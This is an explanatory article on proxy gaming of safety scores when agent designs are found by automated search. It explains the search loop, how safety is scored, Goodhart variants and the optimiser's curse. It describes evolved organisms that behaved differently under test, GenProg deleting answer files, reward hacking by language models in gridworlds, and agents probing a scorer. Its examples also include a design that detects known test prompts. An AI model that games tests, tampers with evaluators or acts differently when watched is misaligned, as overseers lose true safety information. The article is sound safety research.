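# Proxy gaming of safety metrics in evolutionary and search-based agent design

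## How agent designs are searched for and scored for safety

Proxy gaming occurs when a measured score rises without a matching improvement in the property it stands for. The problem is much older than language models, but it also arises in a fairly new kind of program that automatically writes AI agents, scores each one, and builds on those with the best scores. When one of the scores is meant to measure safety, the search can produce an agent that scores as much safer than the one it started from without being much safer.

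An agent of this kind consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it. The model only takes in text and produces text. The software assembles the model's input, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and eventually stops the process. Researchers call this software a scaffold or a harness, and "agent design" here refers to either. *HarnessBank* (2026) lists what a harness contains: prompts, stored knowledge and memory, tool interfaces, the code of the control loop, rules for recovering from errors and for finishing, validators and runtime settings. Researchers change the harness without retraining the model. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold gap in performance from such changes on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).

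An agent's safety depends partly on its harness code. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) let a harness rewrite or reject prompts, switch to another model, retry a call and redact the output. Any of these steps can stop a harmful request or let it through.

### From hand-written designs to searched ones

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) named this line of work and gave it its usual formulation. Earlier programs had mostly reworded prompts and left the rest of the agent alone. The paper splits the problem into a search space (the designs a method can express), a search algorithm (how it explores them) and an evaluation function (how it scores them). It lists safety among the things an evaluation function might measure, along with performance, cost and latency. The experiments optimised only performance, and the paper leaves search over several objectives to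 later work.

The search space was Python code, which can in principle express any workflow. The proposer is the language model that writes new designs, called the meta agent in the paper. It received a framework of under 100 lines and had to fill in one function that takes a task and returns an answer. On a multilingual maths benchmark, the best design it found answered 53.4% of test questions correctly, against 39.0% for the best hand-written design. Both designs ran on GPT-3.5.

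Search systems have since let the proposer rewrite more of an agent's design. In most of the work by Lee and colleagues, a candidate (one design that the search produces and scores) is a single Python file. In *HarnessFlow* (2026), it is a complete executable codebase. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) lets the proposer rewrite the whole repository, including its prompts, tools, control logic and verification steps, except for the minimal interface that the evaluator needs.

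*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) traces how proposers developed from fixed search procedures into coding agents that read the source code, scores and execution traces of earlier candidates and choose what evidence to collect. In the most demanding setting Lee and colleagues tried, the proposer read a median of 82 files per iteration.

A proposer with that much access can work out from the traces both why a design failed and what the scorer rewards. Lee and colleagues argue that using code offers some protection, because coding models tend to propose coherent algorithms rather than brittle hard-coded ones. *HarnessCompass* (2026), however, describes a tendency for proposers that can freely revise the harness against a fixed set of tasks to build in shortcuts that raise the score on those tasks but do not transfer.

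### One pass through the search loop

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) summarizes the procedure as sampling, evaluating and iterating. Systems differ in the details, several of which matter later for safety scores.

The search begins with seed designs, usually well-known ones, such as having the model write out its reasoning before it answers or having several copies of the model debate. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) took seven such seeds from the work of Hu and colleagues. The search program scores the seeds and stores their code with their scores.

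The proposer then reads some of this record and writes new candidates. It may alter one design (mutation) or combine two (crossover). Rosser and Foerster weighted mutation twice as heavily as crossover. In Hu and colleagues' procedure, the proposer describes an idea, codes it, then reviews its own draft twice for novelty. A candidate, its ancestors and its descendants form a lineage, and a trick that enters a lineage early can persist through many generations.

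Next, the program runs every new candidate on the search set, the tasks whose scores guide the search. These sets are small because each candidate needs many model calls. Hu and colleagues used 20 puzzles in one search. Mukherjee and Tanjim used 50 examples per domain, so each example is worth two percentage points.

An acceptance rule now settles which candidates survive as material for later ones. Hu and colleagues hardly had one: they added each new agent to the archive along with its score. Mukherjee and Tanjim are much stricter. They combine three measurements into a joint reward,

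R = accuracy + λₛ · safety − λₜ · tokens,

where tokens are the units of text that the model processes and hence a measure of cost. A candidate must pass a check of its code, a dry run with a fake model, a cheap trial evaluation and a minimum value of R. Only about 30% of roughly 100 proposals per domain get that far, and each of those must then strictly improve on the best R so far. Since λₛ equals 1, a point of measured safety pays for a point of lost accuracy, whatever the source of the safety point. *StarHarness* (2026) puts an even cheaper test in front: the candidate has to change the outcome of one task that the proposer picked, or the loop rejects it without the expensive evaluation.

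Each new round of designs is built from the survivors of the previous one. A typical run by Lee and colleagues scores about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations. Rosser and Foerster ran 20 generations with ten new designs in each. After the last round, a person or a formula picks the final design, which is then tested on held-out tasks that neither the proposer nor the selection rule has seen.

That last condition is easy to meet only partly. *StarHarness* hides its selection tasks from the proposer, but its acceptance rule uses the scores on them, so a design can still survive because it happens to suit those tasks. The system therefore reserves another set for the final evaluation. Other experiments lack such a set. *Learning from Research* (2026) points out that Lee and colleagues optimised and reported performance on the same 89 tasks in their command-line experiment, although they held back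 the test sets until the end in their text-classification experiment. A gain measured only on the search set does not show how much comes from a better design and how much from fitting those particular tasks.

### How safety becomes a number

To select for safety, a search program needs a numerical safety score that it can compare across agents. Researchers often get one by sending each agent attack prompts, which ask for something harmful and often disguise the request, and having a second language model judge the answers. Rosser and Foerster turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into a list of yes/no questions. Each candidate agent answered 100 attack prompts, and a judge model given the principles marked each answer. The candidate's safety score came from those marks, so it depended on the choice of prompts and how the judge interpreted the answers, as well as on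 the agent.

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that make the agent do or say the harmful thing, so lower is better. If the judge labels every answer either harmful or harmless, the safety score is one minus this rate. For agents with tools, the harm may be an action, such as sending a file to a stranger because a web page contained a hidden instruction to do so. An agent that crashes on every task has an attack success rate of zero, which is one reason the rate means little without a score on ordinary tasks.

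When the agent writes software, an evaluator can test security directly instead of relying on a judge's opinion. Yu and colleagues run a proof-of-concept exploit, a small working attack on a known weakness, against the agent's code. Each solution gets a 1 for security if it withstands the exploit and a 0 if not, and a separate 1 or 0 for passing its functional tests. They also report the share of solutions that achieve both, because the two averages give only a range for it. If 80% of solutions are functional and 70% are secure, anywhere from 50% to 70% could be both, depending on how much the successes overlap. Running an exploit gives stronger evidence than a judge's opinion, but it tests only the attacks that somebody wrote down.

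Mukherjee and Tanjim's safety score averages the refusal rate on unsafe requests and the compliance rate on matched harmless ones, with half credit for partial answers. An agent that refuses everything scores 0.5, as does one that complies with everything. They chose this form so that the proposer could not maximise the reward by refusing everything.

### Two scores at once: the Pareto front

With two scores there may be no single best candidate. Suppose a search has produced three:

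| Candidate | Ordinary tasks solved | Attacks answered harmlessly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 62% |
| B | 64% | 76% |
| C | 60% | 70% |

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. B dominates C, but A does not, because C is safer than A. Neither A nor B dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates, here A and B. Many searches keep the whole front as parents for the next generation, so that a cautious design and a capable one can both produce offspring.

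Someone still has to choose one design to deploy, and the choice can depend on the rule used. Adding the two scores favours A, with 142 against 140. Yu and colleagues pick the candidate whose weaker score is highest, a rule that favours B, with 64 against 62. The front also depends only on the scores, so C would still drop out if B got its 76% through a trick and C got its 70% through real resistance to attacks.

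### Defining proxy gaming

Two quantities make this precise. Let S(a) be the safety score that a candidate a would get on average if the evaluator ran it many times on the search set. Let T(a) be the safety that the score stands for, in the situations where people will use the agent. Take some reference design a₀, normally the seed. The candidate is gamed when

S(a) > S(a₀) and T(a) ≤ T(a₀).

The safety score S rose, but the agent's actual safety T did not. Only the direction of each change matters, so S and T don't need a common scale. Nobody observes T directly, so investigators estimate it from other evidence, such as the agent's responses to new attacks or harmless questions, or a reading of its code.

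One weakness of the definition is that it leaves open what T includes. If safety means only that the agent never assists with harm, then an agent that refuses all requests really is safer, and there is no gaming to expose. If safety means avoiding harm while doing the work, the same agent is no safer. The second meaning is more useful for an agent intended for deployment, but the people who run a search need to settle on it before they look at the winners. A candidate with a large rise in S and a small rise in T also falls outside the definition, because it is a real improvement even though its score is inflated.

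An evaluator sees one noisy measurement of S(a), so a score can be wrong by chance as well as through gaming. If two designs each have an even chance of giving a harmless answer on each of 100 prompts, their measured scores will differ by ten points or more about one time in six. Repeated runs average out this error but leave a gamed candidate's score unchanged. Luck in which tasks were drawn is harder to distinguish from gaming. A design may happen to suit the 50 examples in the search set, and its score will then fall on new examples, just as it would if the answers had been written into its code. Telling the two apart requires examining the code or the history of the lineage.

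The definition of proxy gaming does not depend on intent. A proposer may have good reasons to add an instruction to decline doubtful requests. The judge then marks more answers as harmless, and the acceptance rule keeps the change. Ten rounds later, the agent may decline nearly everything, although no component of the search aimed to deceive anyone. A proposer that studied the scorer and deliberately wrote an exploit for it would also produce a gamed candidate, though the deliberate exploit would be worth knowing about for other reasons.

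### Reward hacking, specification gaming and other names

The literature uses several terms for closely related problems. "Proxy gaming" appears in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) alongside Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the term for systems that achieve the measurable stand-in goal but not the intended one. "Specification gaming" is broader, because a specification need not be a score. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) restates the definition by Krakovna and colleagues as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

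The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it formally. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if the proxy ranks one policy (way of behaving) above another and the true reward ranks them the other way round. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, while their true values are 1 and 2.

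Hackability is a property of a pair of measures, unlike gaming, which is judged for each candidate. Both concepts apply to a search over agent designs, because Skalse and colleagues count as optimisation any search that yields a series of candidates and tends towards higher proxy reward. They prove that over all policies, including randomised ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. For any finite set of policies, however, some non-trivial unhackable pair exists. A search scores finitely many designs, so the first result does not carry over directly, but nothing guarantees that the safety metric in use belongs to an unhackable pair.

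*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) comes closest to the definition with S and T. It defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, on whose behaviour the proxy and the true reward correlate. Hacking occurs when optimisation pushes the true reward below the base policy's level. The reference design a₀ plays the same role here, but T only has to fail to rise, because the claim that a search has made an agent safer is false even if T stays the same.

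Some candidates interfere with the scoring rather than the tasks. Skalse and colleagues treat such reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts its anecdotes in a similar way, into systems that game a training signal and systems that break the intended constraints of their environment. In a search over agent designs, both behaviors raise S without changing T, so both count as proxy gaming.

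## Earlier cases of evolved and trained systems exploiting their scores

Researchers in digital evolution had trouble with proxy gaming long before anyone searched over agent designs. They breed programs, simulated creatures and robot controllers by copying, mutation and selection, using a score called a fitness function to decide which individuals breed. Stories of fitness functions going wrong spread mostly by word of mouth until Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked the field's mailing lists for first-hand accounts and published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They chose the accounts for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often a search goes wrong. It is more useful for understanding how exploits arise and what happened after each repair.

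### Repairs that opened new loopholes

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, hoping they would learn to walk. He scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, some of them somersaulting to keep moving. Falling turns height into speed, so a tall body scored well without being able to walk. Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

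Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced motionless towers. He first tried to fix this by scoring how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some creatures then improved their scores nearly tenfold, which looked like a breakthrough in jumping until Krcah watched them move. They consisted of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and they kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

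GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving patches, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers tried it on a sorting program with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted. When another project capped processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

A third experiment compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring function gave full marks to every candidate when the files were missing. The other candidates' code contained no exploit, so inspecting it would not have explained their perfect scores. In each case the researchers changed the fitness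 function or banned the behaviour, and eventually got working repairs.

Sometimes the loophole is a pattern in the test data. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn, within a lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. They reassigned the labels at random in every generation so that networks could not inherit the answers. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score well by reversing its last response. Randomising the order of the objects solved the problem.

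A suspiciously good result can also be genuine. For a signal-routing problem, Babak Hodjat's system produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. He and his colleagues expected to find a bug in the scoring, but when they tested every possible input, every answer was correct. The solutions relied on the order in which the software evaluated the rules, so they needed fewer rules.

### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

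The case closest to safety testing comes from Charles Ofria, who was studying how self-replicating programs, or digital organisms, cope with high mutation rates. An organism in his system could benefit from performing certain computational tasks, which sped up its code and therefore its replication, or from becoming more robust to harmful mutations. Ofria wanted to study robustness by itself, so he tried to block every mutation that increased the replication rate.

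Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment to measure how fast it copied itself. The system eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and returned the others to the population. This should have kept replication rates from rising. They stayed constant at first but later began to climb.

Ofria eventually noticed that he was giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They appeared not to replicate in the test, so the filter let them through, and they then replicated faster than their ancestors in the main population. The organisms did not need to plan this, because the filter itself selected for behaving differently under test. It removed mutants that replicated fast everywhere, leaving those that replicated fast only outside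 the test to survive and multiply.

Ofria first tried to fix this by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms could no longer tell the two environments apart, but they performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and if it passed, it could then replicate faster in the population.

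More testing of the same kind would not have closed this gap. If an organism performs the task with probability p each time, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Five tests would stop about 97% of organisms with p = 0.5, but an organism with p = 0.1 would still pass all five 59% of the time and keep a smaller advantage. Repeated tests therefore favour a rarer version of the behaviour, and in a large population some organisms with the more common version will also pass.

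Ofria's successful repair was to drop the separate test. He instead tracked replication rates along each lineage and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues report the case as an anecdote without measurements, so it doesn't show how quickly such behaviour evolves. It does show that a filter meant to remove one kind of candidate can select for candidates that evade it, and that realistic test inputs remove only part of the problem. The repair is also hard to copy in a search for safe agents, because it relied on directly measuring the replication rate in the main population, which was what Ofria cared about, and nobody can directly measure how safely an agent will behave in use.

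### What evolutionary computation and AI safety can teach each other

*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) explains why such failures are rarely published. An experimenter tries an intuitive fitness function, gets an absurd result, and patches the function, sometimes more than once. The paper then describes the version that worked. The failures look like the experimenter's mistakes from before the real experiment began, so the field may underestimate how common they are.

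Patching a fitness function works tolerably well in simulation, where a failed attempt wastes little more than time. Lehman is concerned about evolution in the real world, where a bad fitness function can do damage before anyone corrects it. He thinks the field could borrow from AI safety, for instance by training models to predict human judgements and using those predictions in place of hand-written scores. It could also adopt benchmarks in which an agent can do harm, since most simulated environments contain nothing of value to damage.

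He also discusses the problem of rough measurements. An accurate evaluation often takes too many resources to run on every candidate, so a search relies on a rougher one, which is easier to exploit. A cleaning robot that people score after a quick glance at the room might hide the mess under a rug. One existing approach uses a learned model to estimate most scores and reserves the accurate evaluation for a few well-chosen candidates. Searches over agent designs face the same trade-off whenever they score safety on a few dozen examples.

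Lehman argues that evolutionary methods could also help test AI systems, because some of them look for many different solutions instead of a single best one. Researchers had already used such a method to find a varied set of images that a vision network confidently misidentified. He hopes biology offers further lessons, since evolution produced cooperation, empathy and fear, which in an abstract sense solve problems that safety researchers work on. This part of his argument is weaker, because he doesn't explain how to turn any of those solutions into a procedure. Lehman leaves open whether evolutionary methods raise safety problems of their own, given that they follow no gradient and sometimes have no explicit objective.

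The name "specification gaming" helped bring cases from the two fields together. It caught on through a list of examples that the researcher Victoria Krakovna put online in 2018, which drew on several earlier collections. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues set out the idea at length in *Specification gaming* (2020), by which time the list had around 60 entries. In one of them, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, people judged through a camera whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object.

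Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification. The algorithm that flipped the block worked correctly, since it found a way to a high reward, and the same inventiveness is welcome when the specification is right. They accept that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to separate the good from the bad. They also argue that the problem gets harder as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole in the specification that a weaker one would miss.

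### Language models trained in gridworlds

Another entry on the list is a boat-racing game in which the agent earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It went in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race. Leike and colleagues included a simplified version, called Boat Race, in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based environments they released in 2017. The specification problems in the set are useful for studying proxy gaming because each has both an observed reward, which the agent can learn from, and a hidden reward, which measures how well it did what the designer wanted.

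Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned nine of these environments into text and ran language models in them. They first tested four models without training them on the task, over 100 episodes of at most 50 steps each. In the Absent Supervisor environment, a short route to the goal crosses a tile the agent should avoid, but the observed reward includes the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged 28.1 on observed reward and 13.4 on hidden reward.

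This first experiment is weak evidence of gaming. The prompts showed the grid and the available moves but left out goals, rewards and safety, so a model could take the bad route without knowing it was bad. A model could also score well out of ignorance. In an environment that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward of 41.3 because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

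The second experiment is more informative because it optimises the observed reward directly. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The method samples a group of attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. The hidden reward played no part in training. The results for the two larger models, with the figures after training approximate, were:

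| Environment and model size | Observed, before | Observed, after | Hidden, before | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B | −50 | 25 | −56 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −62.5 | 40 | −62.5 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B | −24 | 22 | −23 | 0 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35 | 22 | −29 | 0 |

The first row covers two of the three training runs because the third stalled, and the 14B runs stopped before they had fully converged. Training created a gap of about 15 points in Absent Supervisor and about 22 in Boat Race. In Boat Race, the models learned to step back and forth over one arrow tile to collect its reward. Completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50.

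The hidden reward rose with training in every row of Çağatan and Zhao's baseline figures, which doesn't fit their conclusion that training on the observed reward fails to improve hidden performance and can make it worse. The untrained models were so poor that almost any competence raised both scores. Under the definition with S and T, these agents count as real improvements with inflated scores if the untrained model is the reference and the hidden reward fairly measures T. But the hidden reward combines safety with general task success, so its rise does not show that the models became more careful. In Absent Supervisor, they became good at reaching the goal by the forbidden route.

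In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, with no training on the task, completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. The trained Qwen2.5 models earned an observed reward of 22 and a hidden reward of about 0. Anyone who saw only the observed rewards would have judged the agents about equally good.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to a lack of exploration. A language model can interpret the grid well enough to head straight for the nearest reward, so none of its attempts include the safe route, and training can't reinforce a route that the model never takes. Scoring individual steps as well as whole episodes didn't prevent the failure, and neither did giving the model more of its own history. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit. Adding a little extra randomness to the model's word choices had no effect, and adding a lot made its output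 incoherent.

Training did work in the Distributional Shift environment, where the observed reward and the safety score are the same. This suggests that a mismatch between the two caused much of the failure elsewhere, although matching them does not guarantee success. In the Island Navigation environment, most of the trained models entered the water, which ended the episode, because dying quickly lost fewer points than a long, unsuccessful search for the goal.

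These are small models in toy environments, and Çağatan and Zhao name tool-using agents as the next thing to test. There is separate evidence that such agents also exploit their scores. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models from leading developers multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked.

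### When the exploit is in the agent's design

A search over agent designs selects among candidates as digital evolution does, and its candidates run on language models like those in the gridworlds. But the search does not change the model's weights, so any increase in score must come from the prompts, tools and control code, or from the scoring setup.

Some exploits are much easier to find when the agent design is written in code. Çağatan and Zhao had to watch their trained models move around the grid to see what the models had learned, and Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune had to analyse their networks. In an agent design, the equivalent of the trick in Ofria's organisms could be a single line of code that checks whether the input matches a known test prompt. A reviewer can compare the candidate with its parent, find the line, delete it and run the evaluation again without retraining anything.

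Prompts are harder to judge by reading. An instruction to take special care with sensitive topics looks harmless, but it could make the agent more careful or merely more reluctant, depending on how the model responds. The same instruction may also work differently with another model. And a candidate's own code may contain no trace of why it scored well, as in the case of the deleted answer files.

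Because the weights stay fixed, an exploit can also appear quickly. The gridworld models learned theirs over many training updates, but a proposer can add one to an agent design in a single edit. Safety tests of the underlying model will not reveal the exploit, since the model has not changed. If the candidate survives, its descendants can inherit the edit.

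## Why selecting the highest safety score favours gamed candidates

A gamed candidate can win a search even when gamed candidates are rare. To see why, split the score that the search program measures into two parts:

measured score = T + e.

The score is T + e, where T is the candidate's true safety on the same percentage scale and e is everything else that affected the score. The program has access only to the sum. Picking the highest score favours a high e as much as a high T, so the winner's e tends to be well above average.

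The error e also has two parts. One is luck, which changes from run to run because language models answer with some randomness. The other, which gaming increases, is the lasting gap S − T between the score a candidate would average over many runs and its true safety.

### The optimiser's curse

Luck alone can make a search look successful, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a search produces 200 candidates, as many as Rosser and Foerster's 20 generations of ten. None of them is gamed, and all have a true safety of 50%. Each candidate answers 100 attack prompts, with an even chance of a harmless answer to each. The standard error of a score is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or five points. The highest of 200 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.75 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will show about

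50 + 2.75 × 5 ≈ 64%.

The whole 14-point gain is due to chance, and the winner will score 50% on average when retested. With 20 candidates the winner would score about 59%, and with 2,000 about 67%. Testing each of the 200 candidates on 400 prompts instead of 100 would halve the standard error and lower the winner's score to about 57%. If a model always answers a given prompt in the same way, the chance variation comes from which prompts were chosen, so the retest needs new prompts.

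Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. The chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased and whether or not the errors follow a normal distribution. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of the highest score is at least as high as the highest average score. The gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern when they corrected the simulation figures in their 2006 paper.

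Real candidates differ in how safe they are. For the case where T and e are independent and normally distributed, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the expected true value behind a measured score s. If e averages zero and μ is the average of T, it reduces to

μ + (s − μ) · Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e)).

Suppose that μ is 50% and that T and e both have a standard deviation of five points. Half of any excess over the average then reflects true safety. The highest-scoring of 200 candidates would score about 69% and have a true safety of about 60%. Choosing it would be sensible, because it is still the best guess at the safest candidate, but reporting its safety as 69% would be a mistake. Correcting the reported number is a separate problem from choosing a candidate, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows, for randomised experiments,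 that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective.

### Gaming survives a retest

Suppose one of the 200 earlier candidates, all with a true safety of 50%, produces answers that the judge marks as harmless 70% of the time, without being any safer. It will beat all 199 others in about nine searches out of ten. If the evaluator retests the winner on the same metric, a lucky winner drops to about 50%, while the gamed one averages 70% again. The retest therefore makes the gamed candidate look more credible, because its high score replicates.

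Larger searches are also more likely to contain a gamed candidate. If each design independently had a 1% chance of being gamed, a search of 20 candidates would contain at least one gamed candidate 18% of the time, and a search of 200 would do so 87% of the time.

Candidates in a real search are not independent, because the survivors become parents. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, mention evolutionary selection as an important form of selection pressure because each generation comes from the states selected in the one before. A child inherits any gaming edit in its parent's code but not its parent's luck, since it produces its own random answers. Over several generations, selection can therefore build up both T and the lasting gap. How much each grows depends on which edits the proposer finds more easily. The proposer may need many attempts to make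 an agent better at recognising disguised attacks, but it can add an instruction to decline doubtful requests in one line.

The size of the largest errors matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. Long-tailed discrepancies, in which very large errors are not so rare, favour the harmful outcome. Luck on 100 prompts has a thin tail. It adds 20 points or more to a candidate with a true safety of 50% only about once in 30,000 tries, whereas one gaming edit can add that much every time. Their result applies only loosely to safety scores, which cannot rise above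 100%, but it suggests that an occasional large exploit matters more than many small measurement errors.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant use "Goodhart effect" to mean that optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four variants, which often occur together. Their examples come mostly from teaching, wind measurement and public policy, so the agent-design illustrations below are not from their paper.

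The effect in the first calculation is called regressional Goodhart. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest variant to correct, because a Bayesian estimate can discount the score in advance, as the formula with the two variances does.

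In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen because an evaluator learned the relationship from too narrow a range of cases. For example, they might check a judge model against human ratings of the seed agents' answers and find agreement. Fifteen generations later, the agents may write answers unlike any in that check, and the judge may score them wrongly. The relationship can also change beyond a certain point, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above its design limit. The first instructions to be careful may help an agent reject disguised attacks. Later ones may mostly make it refuse harmless requests, so that the safety score rises slowly while T, understood as avoiding harm while doing the work, falls. *Embedded Agency* considers this variant harder to anticipate than the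 regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

Causal Goodhart arises when an intervention changes what the proxy measures. A teacher who alters grades raises the metric without teaching anyone, and the patch that deleted GenProg's answer files did much the same. The intervention can also act on a step between behaviour and score. If an evaluator counts harmful actions in an activity log, a candidate that stops writing to the log looks safe whatever it does. A third form involves a shared cause. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on two related tests may both rise, but each score then predicts the other less well.

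The fourth variant, adversarial Goodhart, requires another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant name one group of cases after a supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. A proposer that is told to raise the safety score and given access to the scoring code has a similar incentive. It might write a check for the known test prompts into the agent. This counts as adversarial if one treats the proposer as an agent, and as causal if one treats it as part of the search machinery. The edit has the same effect on S and T either way.

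### What happens under stronger selection

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how a true reward changes as selection on a proxy gets stronger. They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people as the "gold" standard. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements.

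The simplest selection method they tested was best-of-n. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues expressed the strength of this selection as a KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. Choosing from 200 answers gives a KL of about 4.3, choosing from 1,000 about 5.9 and choosing from 60,000 about 10. With d as the square root of KL, the gold reward followed the curve

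R(d) = d(α − βd),

measured from the average reward without selection. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The true reward rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β, and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Any stronger selection picks answers that are worse on average than an answer taken at random.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the curve beyond n = 1,000 was a prediction. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional noise would reduce the gain but not reverse it. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and so withstood more selection. The experiments did not cover adversarial Goodhart, because the models were too weak to manipulate the scoring deliberately.

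The decline is very slow in terms of samples. If the true reward peaked at n = 1,000, the formula would bring it back to its starting level only at about 50 billion answers. This slow decline may not carry over to a search over agent designs, because best-of-n always draws from the same unchanged model, while a design search builds on the candidates it has already selected. In this respect it is more like reinforcement learning, where each update starts from the previous one. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and that the gold reward followed a different curve, d(α − β log d). They warn against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise.

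Later work has extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked at how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly with

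√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL that the optimiser may use. Once K exceeds about log M, stronger selection stops helping and risks over-optimisation.

They tested how the peak true reward depends on the amount of data, M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and raising M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the peak followed √log M closely (R² = 0.992). log M fitted almost as well (0.990), and both fitted far better than M itself (0.571). √log M rises by only about 40% over this 500-fold increase in data.

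Aouad and colleagues compare reward optimisation to choosing the best of many independent normal draws using noisy comparisons. This is close to the example of the 200 candidates, and it explains the square root, since the expected maximum of n such draws grows like √(2 log n) for large n. If the same reasoning applies to agent designs, which is an extrapolation, a search that scores thousands of candidates on a few dozen safety examples soon uses up the information in those examples. Both teams used another model as the true standard and selected single answers, so their constants cannot be used to predict when true safety will start to fall in a design search.

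### Skalse's theorem

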